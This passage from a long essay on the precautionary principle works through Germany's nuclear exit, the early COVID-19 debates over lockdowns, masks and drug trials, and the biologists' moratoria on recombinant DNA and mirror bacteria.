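Jarvis also asked how dangerous the reactors would have had to be for the closures to pay off. Suppose that without the decision of 2011 the reactors would have closed in the same order, but with the last one going in 2032. At €3 billion a year, the exit costs €63 billion over 21 years. A high estimate for the cost of Fukushima is €640 billion. If there could be at most one such accident, the chance of it would have to be at least

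63/640 ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

American Council on Science and Health's *Nuclear Power* reports the same calculation from the first draft, where the higher costs gave one in three.

Jarvis calls a 10% chance of an accident far greater than even the most conservative estimates for Germany. The worldwide record of one accident per 7,250 reactor-years is less reassuring. At that rate, running 17 reactors for ten more years (170 reactor-years) carries about a 2.3% chance of an accident and an expected loss of about €15 billion, still well short of €63 billion. German reactors faced no tsunamis and were probably safer than average, but the worldwide rate is based on only two accidents and could be several times too high or too low.

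Maximin, which Gardiner would use only if a threat is realistic and nobody has reliable probabilities, needs no such rate. It gives different answers depending on what counts as a loss. The table extends the yearly averages over 21 years and uses Fukushima as the worst case:

| | No major accident | A Fukushima-scale accident |
|---|---|---|
| Close early | €63 billion; 7,700 to 14,700 deaths | €63 billion; 7,700 to 14,700 deaths |
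| Keep running | No extra cost or deaths | €640 billion; about 2,400 deaths |

Maximin favours closing the reactors if outcomes are measured in money, because the worst financial outcome comes from keeping them, but if outcomes are measured in deaths, keeping them is better even if an accident is certain. A worse accident could reverse the result for deaths, since estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe. Choosing which worst case to plan for therefore requires a judgement about which accidents are likely enough to matter.

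### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein based his case against strong precaution on this kind of trade-off, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong principle requires regulation wherever an activity might do harm, but regulation can also do harm by pushing people towards a more dangerous substitute, depriving them of a useful product, or making them poorer and so less healthy. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid both regulation and inaction, so the principle rules out every option.

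Both shutdowns fit the argument well. Running reactors might cause a meltdown, replacing them with coal pollutes the air, and higher electricity prices leave some people unable to keep warm. In each case the evidence of harm at least meets the standard in the Wingspread statement.

Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they apply it only to the dangers they notice. People judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind, and they react to a frightening outcome with little regard for its probability. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to trust whatever seems natural, and overlook the side effects of intervening in a complicated system. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, similarly explains why 81% of Germans supported the nuclear exit in a 2015 survey. Many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from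 air pollution to a particular power station.

This explains the support but does not show that it was irrational. Some voters may have known about coal smoke and still cared more about a region becoming uninhabitable. Others expected renewable power to replace the reactors. A survey that measures only support for the exit cannot distinguish these voters from people who overlooked the harm from coal smoke.

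Sunstein's argument works against the strong principle but has little force against Principle 15, which only forbids using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, also describe a moderate version, common in international law, under which possible severe harm is a reason to act but does not require action whatever the drawbacks. There can be reasons on both sides without contradiction, but the official still has to weigh them, and the moderate version does not specify how.

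One suggestion is to give special weight to risks that people have not agreed to bear. Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur, whom Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss, argue that a person may play Russian roulette alone but may not aim at someone who has not consented, however small the chance of a shot. This explains well why a reactor's neighbours may object, but it does not settle whether to close the reactor or a coal plant, because the people downwind of the coal plant have not consented either. Sunstein himself has since accepted a limited role for precaution against catastrophes.

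### Peterson's incoherence argument

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He argued that a precautionary rule for choosing between options conflicts with basic conditions on rational choice. By a "fatal" outcome he meant one bad enough to trigger precaution. In simplified form, his conditions are:

- Precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the one less likely to do so is better.
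- Dominance: an option that turns out at least as well in every circumstance, and better in some, is better.
- The Archimedean condition: any improvement in the non-fatal outcomes can be exactly cancelled by some small but real increase in the chance of a fatal one.
- Ordering: the chooser can rank all the options, without going round in circles.

Suppose two energy plans each carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown, in exactly the same circumstances. Without a meltdown, plan A provides expensive electricity and plan B provides cheap electricity, so B is better by dominance. If B's chance of a meltdown is then raised, the Archimedean condition implies that at some higher chance, perhaps 1.1 in 1,000, the two plans are equally good. But A now has the lower chance of a meltdown, so the precaution condition implies that A is strictly better, which contradicts the plans being equally good.

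The contradiction arises because the precaution condition allows no increase in the chance of catastrophe for the sake of other benefits, while the Archimedean condition implies that some increase is always worth it. Peterson thought the precautionary rule had to be rejected. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that a defender of precaution can reject the Archimedean condition instead, because some losses may not be comparable with cheaper electricity. He also objected that Peterson's precaution condition does not express what the precautionary principle requires. Peterson published a rejoinder defending his conclusion.

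Boyer-Kassem is right that the Archimedean condition begs the question against anyone who believes in an absolute ban on risking ruin, but the condition is reasonable for the shutdowns. Cheaper electricity prevented deaths from cold in Japan, so refusing every trade-off means accepting any number of those deaths to make a meltdown slightly less likely. Peterson's condition also requires the chooser to know which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, and many precautionary rules, including Gardiner's, are meant for cases where nobody knows that. The theorem is therefore a good objection to giving catastrophe absolute priority, but it does not rule out a principle that requires action only above some threshold of evidence and takes into account the harm the action does.

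### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to build that allowance into the principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he starts from much the same rule as Principle 15. Officials then fill in a template that names a harm, the level of knowledge needed to act, and a precaution. To be proportionate, the response must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle doesn't also forbid the precaution, and efficient, meaning that officials choose the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement. To find a version that works, officials set a safety target, then use the weakest knowledge requirement that yields a consistent recommendation.

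Suppose the precautionary principle forbids any policy that could kill hundreds of people through a plausible mechanism. It would forbid running reactors, because a meltdown could kill that many, and it would also forbid closing them and burning more coal, because the air pollution could too. Officials must therefore raise the knowledge requirement until it excludes one of the two dangers. Data on air pollution and deaths are plentiful, while nobody has observed a meltdown at a German plant, so a stricter requirement would probably exclude the meltdown first. The principle would then forbid the closures, as a demand for statistical proof would in this case.

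The answer changes if the target is to avoid making a region uninhabitable. Coal smoke does not do that, so closing reactors is consistent. But efficiency favours cheaper measures that meet the same target, such as higher sea walls and better-protected backup generators. It might also favour closing the coal plants first and the reactors later, as renewable power grew.

Steel's test answers Sunstein's objection because it rules out any version of the precautionary principle that forbids everything. It can give a definite answer without a numerical probability, but only after someone has chosen the safety target. Officials still have to consider likelihood when deciding whether a sea wall is good enough. No wall removes the danger entirely, so they must judge how much remaining risk the target allows.

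### Randall's evidence, threat and remedy

The economist Alan Randall builds likelihood into the precautionary principle. In his general form, evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T* calls for a remedy more potent than *R*. A threat is a chance of harm, so its seriousness depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. The strength of the evidence is separate from both. A small estimated chance of a meltdown may be supported by a good engineering study, while a large one may be only a guess.

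A useful feature of the scheme is that less evidence and a smaller threat are enough to justify a remedy if it is likely to reveal more about the danger. By this standard, Japan had a strong case for stopping vulnerable reactors while engineers checked their defences against earthquakes and floods, and for restarting those that passed. The case weakened as the checks dragged on through the cold winters. Germany's permanent closures needed stronger evidence at the outset because they produced little knowledge about reactor safety.

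The scheme gives no definite answer, because Randall leaves officials to decide where *E*, *T* and *R* lie. They cannot tell whether the threat exceeds *T* without judging likelihood. Randall accepts that the principle cannot settle a decision alone, and would combine it with ordinary risk management and weigh it against other moral and economic considerations. This makes Randall's version much harder to refute than the strong principle, but it also means that two officials could accept the whole scheme and still disagree about every reactor.

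### Hartzell-Nichols's principle for catastrophes

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols avoids many of these conflicts by replacing the single precautionary principle with several, each for a particular kind of threat. Her principle for catastrophes covers threats that could severely harm many millions of people. It can apply without precise probabilities if people understand how the catastrophe would happen and the conditions for it are building up. The precautions must aim to prevent the catastrophe and must not create a new one.

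The Fukushima accident fell far below that scale, but some officials feared much worse. In March 2011 Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, prepared a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres from the plant, including Tokyo. If evacuating a large part of the capital counts as severe harm, the principle could apply to reactors near big cities. In that case, Japan had reason to keep those with inadequate defences closed until their operators had improved the defences. The case for closing reactors is weaker in Germany, where a meltdown was no more likely in 2011 than in 2010.

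Climate change fits Hartzell-Nichols's conditions more clearly, since scientists understand the mechanism and greenhouse gases are accumulating. Jarvis estimated that the German closures added about 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.06% of global fossil-fuel emissions. He left the climate damage out of his total because the European Union caps emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany should force cuts elsewhere. It is unclear whether an addition of this size counts as creating a threat of catastrophe. The principle forbids almost any use of coal if every contribution counts, but almost none if a contribution must be decisive.

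Limiting precaution to catastrophes prevents most of the paralysis that worried Sunstein, because few measures threaten millions of people. But the principle gives no guidance on the cold homes in Japan or the hundreds of deaths a year from German coal, because neither harm is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Officials need another way to weigh those deaths against a meltdown. They also face Munthe's challenge again, because they must judge whether the evacuation of Tokyo was realistic or merely conceivable, and how much to spend preventing it.

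## COVID-19 in the spring of 2020

Useful data about COVID-19 arrived within months, while scientists were still arguing in public about whether to act without them. Evidence about benzene had taken years to arrive, and no evidence ever arrived about a meltdown at a German reactor.

### A call for travel limits in January

On 23 January 2020, Chatham House's expert comment *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reported just over 500 confirmed cases in five countries. Three days later, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, urged governments to restrict travel, although nobody yet knew how contagious or deadly the virus was. They argued that early figures would be too low, because small samples often miss the few "superspreaders" who cause many of the infections, and early counts leave out many deaths that occur some time after people fall ill. Temperature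 checks at airports were unreliable because nobody knew whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus. Cutting travel would slow the virus whatever the true numbers were.

Norman and his co-authors also repeated the ruin argument that Taleb had used against GM crops, but it added little, because COVID-19 itself was never likely to kill everyone. Comparing ordinary harms can justify early travel limits, since a few weeks of restricted travel do far less harm than a pandemic, provided the limits come early enough to work.

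Their claim that nearly all the uncertainty pointed towards a worse outcome was too strong. Deaths lag behind infections, which makes early estimates of the fatality rate too low, but doctors also miss mild infections, which makes the estimates too high. In March, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, known for his criticism of weak medical research, based his argument on the missed infections.

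### Ioannidis and Lipsitch

Ioannidis (2020) wrote in *A fiasco in the making?*, published by the health news site STAT on 17 March, that governments were making major decisions without reliable data. The World Health Organization (WHO) had reported that 3.4% of known patients died, but most countries were testing mainly people who were seriously ill. Ioannidis thought the true number of infections might be three times the number detected, or 300 times.

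The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* was the one place where doctors had tested everybody. Seven of its 700 infected passengers and crew had died, or 1.0%, but most of the passengers were elderly. Adjusting for the ages of the American population reduced the rate to 0.125%. Because this estimate rested on only seven deaths, Ioannidis allowed for a rate five times lower or higher. More passengers might also die, and tourists might differ in health from other people, so he settled on a range of 0.05% to 1%. At the bottom of that range, he wrote, COVID-19 would be less deadly than seasonal flu, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational".

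As an illustration, Ioannidis supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and 0.3% of those infected would die. That gives about 10,000 deaths, which he thought would be lost in the statistical noise of an ordinary flu season. He also described a pessimistic scenario with more than 40 million deaths worldwide, but did not endorse it. He asked governments to test random samples of the population at regular intervals. He wrote that short restrictions might be bearable, but that nobody knew what months of lockdown would do.

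Hilda Bastian, in *A critical look at a preprint inferring the Covid-19 infection fatality rate*, pointed out that only half of the ship's deaths had occurred when Ioannidis wrote. But his assumption about how many people would catch the virus mattered more. This table applies his fatality rates to 330 million Americans:

| Fatality rate | Deaths if 1% catch the virus | Deaths if 50% catch it |
|---|---|---|
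| 0.05% | 1,650 | 82,500 |
| 0.3% | 9,900 | 495,000 |
| 1% | 33,000 | 1.65 million |

Ioannidis gave no reason to expect the epidemic to stop at 1%. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied in STAT the next day that it would not stop by itself until nearly half the population was immune (*We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, 2020). He assumed that each case would infect about two other people at first. At that rate, once half the population is immune, each case infects only one other person on average, and the epidemic stops growing.

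Lipsitch agreed that the number of infections and the fatality rate were both unknown. But the number of severe cases depends on the two multiplied together, and hospitals could observe that number directly. If there were ten times as many infections as doctors had assumed, each would be a tenth as dangerous and the wards would be just as full. At the peak in Wuhan, the proportion of people who were critically ill would have filled every intensive care bed in the United States if the same proportion of Americans had been. Guangzhou, which acted earlier in its epidemic, needed a hundredth as many beds at its peak, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported. Comparing two cities cannot show how much of that difference came from timing, but the difference was a reason to take timing seriously.

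Lipsitch also did not take a low case count as reassurance. At a press conference on 11 March, he said that everywhere in the United States, either there were many cases or nobody had looked for them (Harvard School of Public Health, 2020). He was less sure about particular measures. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), he called the decision on closing schools an "agonizing" balance.

Delay was dangerous because people need intensive care about three weeks after infection. Governor Andrew Cuomo said that infections in New York were doubling about every three days. At that rate, they would double seven times in three weeks, a 128-fold increase, so a hospital that was only busy could already be on course to be overwhelmed. Waiting two weeks for survey results would let infections grow about 25-fold.

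In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) accused Ioannidis of the delay fallacy, a term from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The fallacy is to put off a decision because more will be known later, without considering the damage that waiting can make unavoidable, as in the earlier example of clean power plants. An epidemic that doubles every three days makes such damage unavoidable very quickly.

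The accusation is only partly fair, because a government could run the survey Ioannidis wanted while it restricted gatherings. Lipsitch wanted more data too, and after a phone call with Ioannidis he found that they agreed on more than he had thought. They disagreed about what to do until the results came in. Lipsitch had the better argument, because a government can lift a restriction after a month but cannot undo a month of infections. That argument supports temporary measures, though, and it weakens each time a government renews them without having collected the data.

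### Deaths, surveys and the effect of restrictions

The United States passed 10,000 recorded deaths in early April, about three weeks after Ioannidis's article. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that 932,000 more Americans died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. They estimated 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide, with a range of 13.2 to 16.6 million. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, put the worldwide total at about 15.9 million. These totals include people who died because the pandemic disrupted other medical care.

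Critics still bring up Ioannidis's smaller number, about 10,000 American deaths, which Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* discussed again two years later. His arithmetic was correct for an epidemic that reached 1% of Americans, and he did not present the number as a forecast, but it was a poor guide to the danger.

Ioannidis was right that the official fatality rate of 3.4% was far too high. But *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), which drew on more than 2,000 antibody surveys, estimates that the American rate was 1.28% in April 2020, with a range of 0.77% to 1.88%, and 0.91% by July. The July estimate is near the top of Ioannidis's range, and both estimates are at least three times his mid-range guess. The risk of death rose steeply with age, from about 0.002% at age 7 to 1% at 60 and 20% at 90.

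Ioannidis's later estimate was lower. *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (Ioannidis, 2020) found a median rate of 0.27% across 51 locations, and 0.57% in those with the most deaths. A median gives a lightly affected place with a young population as much weight as a badly hit one with many old people, so the 0.27% figure is consistent with a higher rate for the United States.

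The random surveys Ioannidis had asked for proved feasible. Spanish researchers began testing people from about 36,000 randomly chosen households on 27 April, and found that only about 5% of the population had antibodies. This answered his question about how far the virus had spread and confirmed Lipsitch's warning that no country was close to immunity.

It is much harder to establish what the early restrictions achieved. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated with a model that imposing the same measures a week earlier in the United States would have prevented about 36,000 of the 65,000 deaths recorded there by 3 May 2020. The result follows mainly from the exponential growth of infections. It also assumes that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when fewer were frightened.

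Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that restrictions in 11 European countries had saved about 3 million lives by early May. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke concluded that lockdowns that spring reduced deaths by only about 3%, though other researchers have sharply criticised their choice of studies. Much of the gap arises because Flaxman's team compared the restrictions with an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour, while Herby and his co-authors compared lockdowns with milder policies like Sweden's.

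Frightened people stay at home even without orders. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses in neighbouring counties with different rules, and found that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of a 60% fall in customer traffic. This reduces both the benefits and the economic costs that we can attribute to the orders.

Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Taiwan and New Zealand controlled their borders early and had fewer deaths than expected over the first two years of the pandemic. Japan also had fewer deaths than expected, although its government had no power to impose a lockdown. Peru imposed a strict lockdown in March 2020, after fewer than a hundred confirmed cases, and its deaths over the two years were almost double the expected number. Msemburi and colleagues warn against ranking countries' responses by such figures.

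The same difficulty affects estimates of the harm. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues found that schoolchildren in 15 countries lost about a third of a year's learning, but the pandemic would have disrupted some of their schooling even if no government had closed schools.

### Failed forecasts

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (June 2020) criticised the models that had alarmed governments. New York's officials had thought they might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but the actual number was 896. The three blamed poor data, unrealistic assumptions about how people mix, and formulas that turn small errors into large ones. They thought the panic had also done harm, because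 people with heart attacks had avoided hospitals and doctors had delayed cancer treatment.

Later evaluations found that many COVID-19 case forecasts were inaccurate. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat the simple assumption that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers some 9.7 million forecasts and reports that, while the largest waves were growing, the ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so less than half the time. Combining many models gave better results.

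*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends the most alarming figures on the grounds that they described what would happen if nobody did anything, and that people who hear such figures change their behaviour. That is a fair defence of worst-case scenarios, but it doesn't excuse the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, whose model assumed social distancing and still greatly overestimated New York's need for intensive care.

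Taleb and colleagues agreed that the forecasts were useless but drew a different lesson. They argued that a single predicted death toll is the wrong tool for a process that multiplies. Let *r* be the total growth of an epidemic over some period and *X* = *e*ʳ the resulting number of deaths, starting from one. Suppose *r* follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, so that the chance of exceeding any value *a* is *e*^(−*λa*). Then

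P(*X* > *x*) = P(*r* > ln *x*) = *e*^(−*λ* ln *x*) = *x*^(−*λ*).

The number of deaths therefore has a fat tail even though the growth does not. If *λ* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of any real sample keeps rising as data accumulate. Taleb and colleagues concluded that governments should plan for extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes. No real epidemic can grow exponentially for ever, but the formula explains why small errors in early growth rates made so many forecasts badly wrong.

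They made a related objection to another paper by Ioannidis, which compared the daily risk to people under 65 in many badly hit places with the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Unlike a car crash, an infection can lead to more infections, so a contagious disease can become a disaster for a country even when the risk to each person is small.

### The tail of past epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) had already looked for a fat tail in the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each of which killed more than 1,000 people. They estimated that, for large *x*, the chance of more than *x* deaths falls as *x*^(−1/*ξ*), with *ξ* = 1.62. Any *ξ* of 1 or more implies an infinite average death toll. Since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, they built that limit into their distribution. The average death toll for epidemics that killed more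 than 200,000 people then came to 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the records.

The estimate is based on only 25 epidemics above that threshold. Its standard error is 0.52, so a rough 95% interval for *ξ* is 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values at which the average is finite even without the limit.

Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 epidemics were only the most famous ones, and that thousands of others might have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues answered that small outbreaks do not affect the tail, and that the estimate changed little when they left out epidemics at random. They are right about small outbreaks, but as the physicist Álvaro Corral noted, leaving out more records cannot correct for those already missing. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he found only one epidemic in the list between 750 and 1450, the Black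 Death. He also named ten epidemics in Spain that had each killed more than 10,000 people but were missing from the list.

Corral showed that a log-normal curve, whose tail is thinner than any power law's, fits the same data equally well. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the expected final toll is about 109 million under the log-normal curve, and infinite under Cirillo and Taleb's power law before they apply the population limit. Recorded epidemics that killed at least a million people killed 21 million on average. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) tried several ways of imposing the limit and got average tolls between 2.7 and 29.9 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, but there are too few data to choose between the methods.

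One of the 72 epidemics killed about 138 million people, and Corral stressed that the risk is enormous even under the log-normal curve. But past epidemics are a poor guide to how deadly a particular new virus is. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted "better-safe-than-sorry" responses until scientists had measured a new disease, and wanted governments to abandon exaggerated forecasts afterwards. Taleb and colleagues replied that nothing anyone learns about a disease changes the tail. Ioannidis seems right on this point. Once researchers knew from surveys that roughly 1% of infected people died, they could expect at most about 80 million deaths, a terrible toll but far short of extinction, unless the virus mutated or hospitals collapsed.

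### Face masks

Taleb and colleagues described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to act early, and preferred cheap measures that slow transmission, such as face masks. In April 2020 Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and four colleagues made the precautionary case for masks in the medical journal *BMJ*. Earlier trials, mostly on flu, had found no clear benefit for the public, but Greenhalgh and her colleagues argued that masks cost little and that even a small effect could save many lives. If masks cut the number of people each case infects by 10%, the tenth round of infection would be about 65% smaller (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

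Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall objected that masks might also do harm, for instance by making people careless, and that precaution therefore did not clearly favour wearing them. Their objection is in principle the same as Sunstein's, but most of the suggested harms were minor and easy to reverse.

The main trials since then gave these results for people advised or encouraged to wear masks, compared with those who were not:

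| | Participants | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trial, infection | 4,862 | 18% lower | 46% lower to 23% higher |
| Bangladesh trial, infection with symptoms | 342,183 | 9% lower | 18% lower to no change |
| Cochrane review, flu-like or COVID-like illness | 276,917 in 9 trials | 5% lower | 16% lower to 9% higher |
| Cochrane review, confirmed flu or COVID-19 | 13,919 in 6 trials | 1% higher | 28% lower to 42% higher |

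In the spring of 2020 Henning Bundgaard and colleagues gave half of their Danish volunteers 50 surgical masks each and advised them to wear one outside the home for a month. In that group 42 people (1.8%) became infected, compared with 53 (2.1%) in the control group. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of the risk. If masks cut a wearer's risk by a fifth, a trial of this size had only about a 19% chance of a statistically significant result. It also could not measure how well masks protect other people, which was a large part of the case for wearing them. Many newspapers nevertheless reported that masks had failed.

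Jason Abaluck, Mushfiq Mobarak and colleagues tested whole communities instead. They handed out and promoted masks in half of 600 Bangladeshi villages, which raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. The rate of symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests was 9% lower in those villages. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht later pointed out that the two groups had nearly the same number of these infections, 1,086 with the programme and 1,106 without it. The rates differed because the staff, who knew which villages had received masks, enrolled about 14,000 more people there. If the extra people were healthier than average, some or all of the apparent benefit could be an error.

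In a 2023 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, Tom Jefferson and colleagues concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference. Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, but Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called it misleading to say that the review showed masks don't work. The review's confidence intervals support her, because they are compatible both with masks preventing more than a quarter of confirmed infections and with masks doing nothing. Many people in these trials also ignored the advice to wear a mask. In a Norwegian trial published in 2024, 8.9% of people asked to wear masks in public for two weeks reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the control group, but participants knew which group they were in.

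The trials are therefore good evidence that advising people to wear masks does not halve infections. They do not rule out a reduction of 10% or 20%, which would easily justify a measure that imposes little burden while an epidemic is growing. Years of compulsory masks in schools would be a greater burden and so would need better evidence.

### The RECOVERY trial

Researchers tested drugs far more successfully. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford enrolled the first patient in the RECOVERY trial on 19 March 2020, two days after Ioannidis's article appeared. Doctors across Britain randomly assigned hospitalized COVID-19 patients to usual care or to one of several drugs.

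On 5 June Horby and Landray announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, did not help. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received it had died, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 3% lower death rate to a 23% higher one. Unlike the Danish mask trial, this trial ruled out a substantial benefit.

Eleven days later they reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The drug reduced the death rate from 25.7% to 22.9% overall, and from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators. Among patients who needed no oxygen, the death rate was higher with the drug (17.8% against 14.0%), though this difference could have been chance.

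Before the trial, many doctors had reasoned that hydroxychloroquine was cheap and familiar and might work, much as Greenhalgh did about masks. American regulators authorised it for emergency use in March and withdrew the authorisation in June. The WHO had advised against routine use of steroids, partly because it feared they would slow the body's clearance of the virus. Anyone who relied only on plausible mechanisms could easily have given patients the wrong drug.

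RECOVERY had far more statistical power than the mask trials because so many of its patients died. Its dexamethasone comparison included 1,592 deaths, while the Danish mask trial recorded 95 infections. Restrictions are harder to test, but in May 2020 Norwegian researchers tested gym closures by letting half of 3,764 gym members return before the rest. Only one member tested positive, so the trial provided little evidence about the effect of opening gyms in a city where the virus was spreading fast.

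## Moratoria on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In 1974, biologists asked their colleagues to hold back from experiments with bacteria carrying genes from other species. In 2024, biologists made a similar request about bacteria made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Neither kind of experiment had yet harmed anyone, so there were no patients to study, whereas doctors could test dexamethasone because thousands of people were already ill with COVID-19. Researchers safely tested the danger from the 1974 experiments within a few years and then dropped most of the restrictions. The danger from mirror bacteria is harder to test because the most direct way would be to create them.

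### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put this recombinant DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it as it multiplies. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to the public.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for making toxins or resisting antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already shelved an experiment of the second kind.

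The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay might end some worthwhile research. They asked for a pause only until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to oversee experiments on the hazards and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

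### Asilomar and the 1976 rules

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the research resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk:

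| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the bacteria more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Work with DNA from animal viruses or from mammals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly elsewhere |
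| High | Combinations that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |

The scientists still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They accepted that the first risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and expected to revise them in either direction. The NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a separate scale for weakened bacteria. The guidelines bound only laboratories with NIH funding, but companies generally followed them too.

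### The evidence for relaxing the rules

K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, turned out to survive poorly outside them. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. Few such specialists had been at Asilomar, where the organisers had acknowledged that molecular biologists rarely study infection. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium is less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident.

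Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH tested one of the main fears directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 in a maximum-containment laboratory. In 1979 they reported that mice fed or injected with the live bacteria did not become infected. Polyoma virus itself infects mice at very low doses, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting any danger. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

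James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it and argued that nobody had shown any danger. The rules did slow some valuable work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its research on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. The company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria first, using a gene built by chemists, which the strictest rules did not cover. Berg, by contrast, wrote in 2008 that the meeting had earned public trust and that countless experiments since then had caused no known harm to public health.

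Both had a point. The alarm was false, at least for K-12, but that doesn't make the original decision a bad one, just as Ford wasn't necessarily wrong to buy vaccine because the swine flu epidemic never came. The full moratorium lasted only seven months. Most importantly, the scientists asked for experiments on the hazards and allowed them under strict containment, whereas the Philippine Supreme Court's ruling on aubergines blocked the trials that might have reduced the uncertainty.

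The complaint that the public had little say is harder to answer, because scientists chose the participants at Asilomar and kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, summoned researchers from Harvard and MIT to a hearing and told them to speak plain English. A review board of residents then decided that the research could continue with some extra safeguards. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) argue in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* that the city's clear rules helped attract the biotechnology company Biogen. Having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

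### Why mirror bacteria alarmed biologists

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. None exists, and the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that one could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

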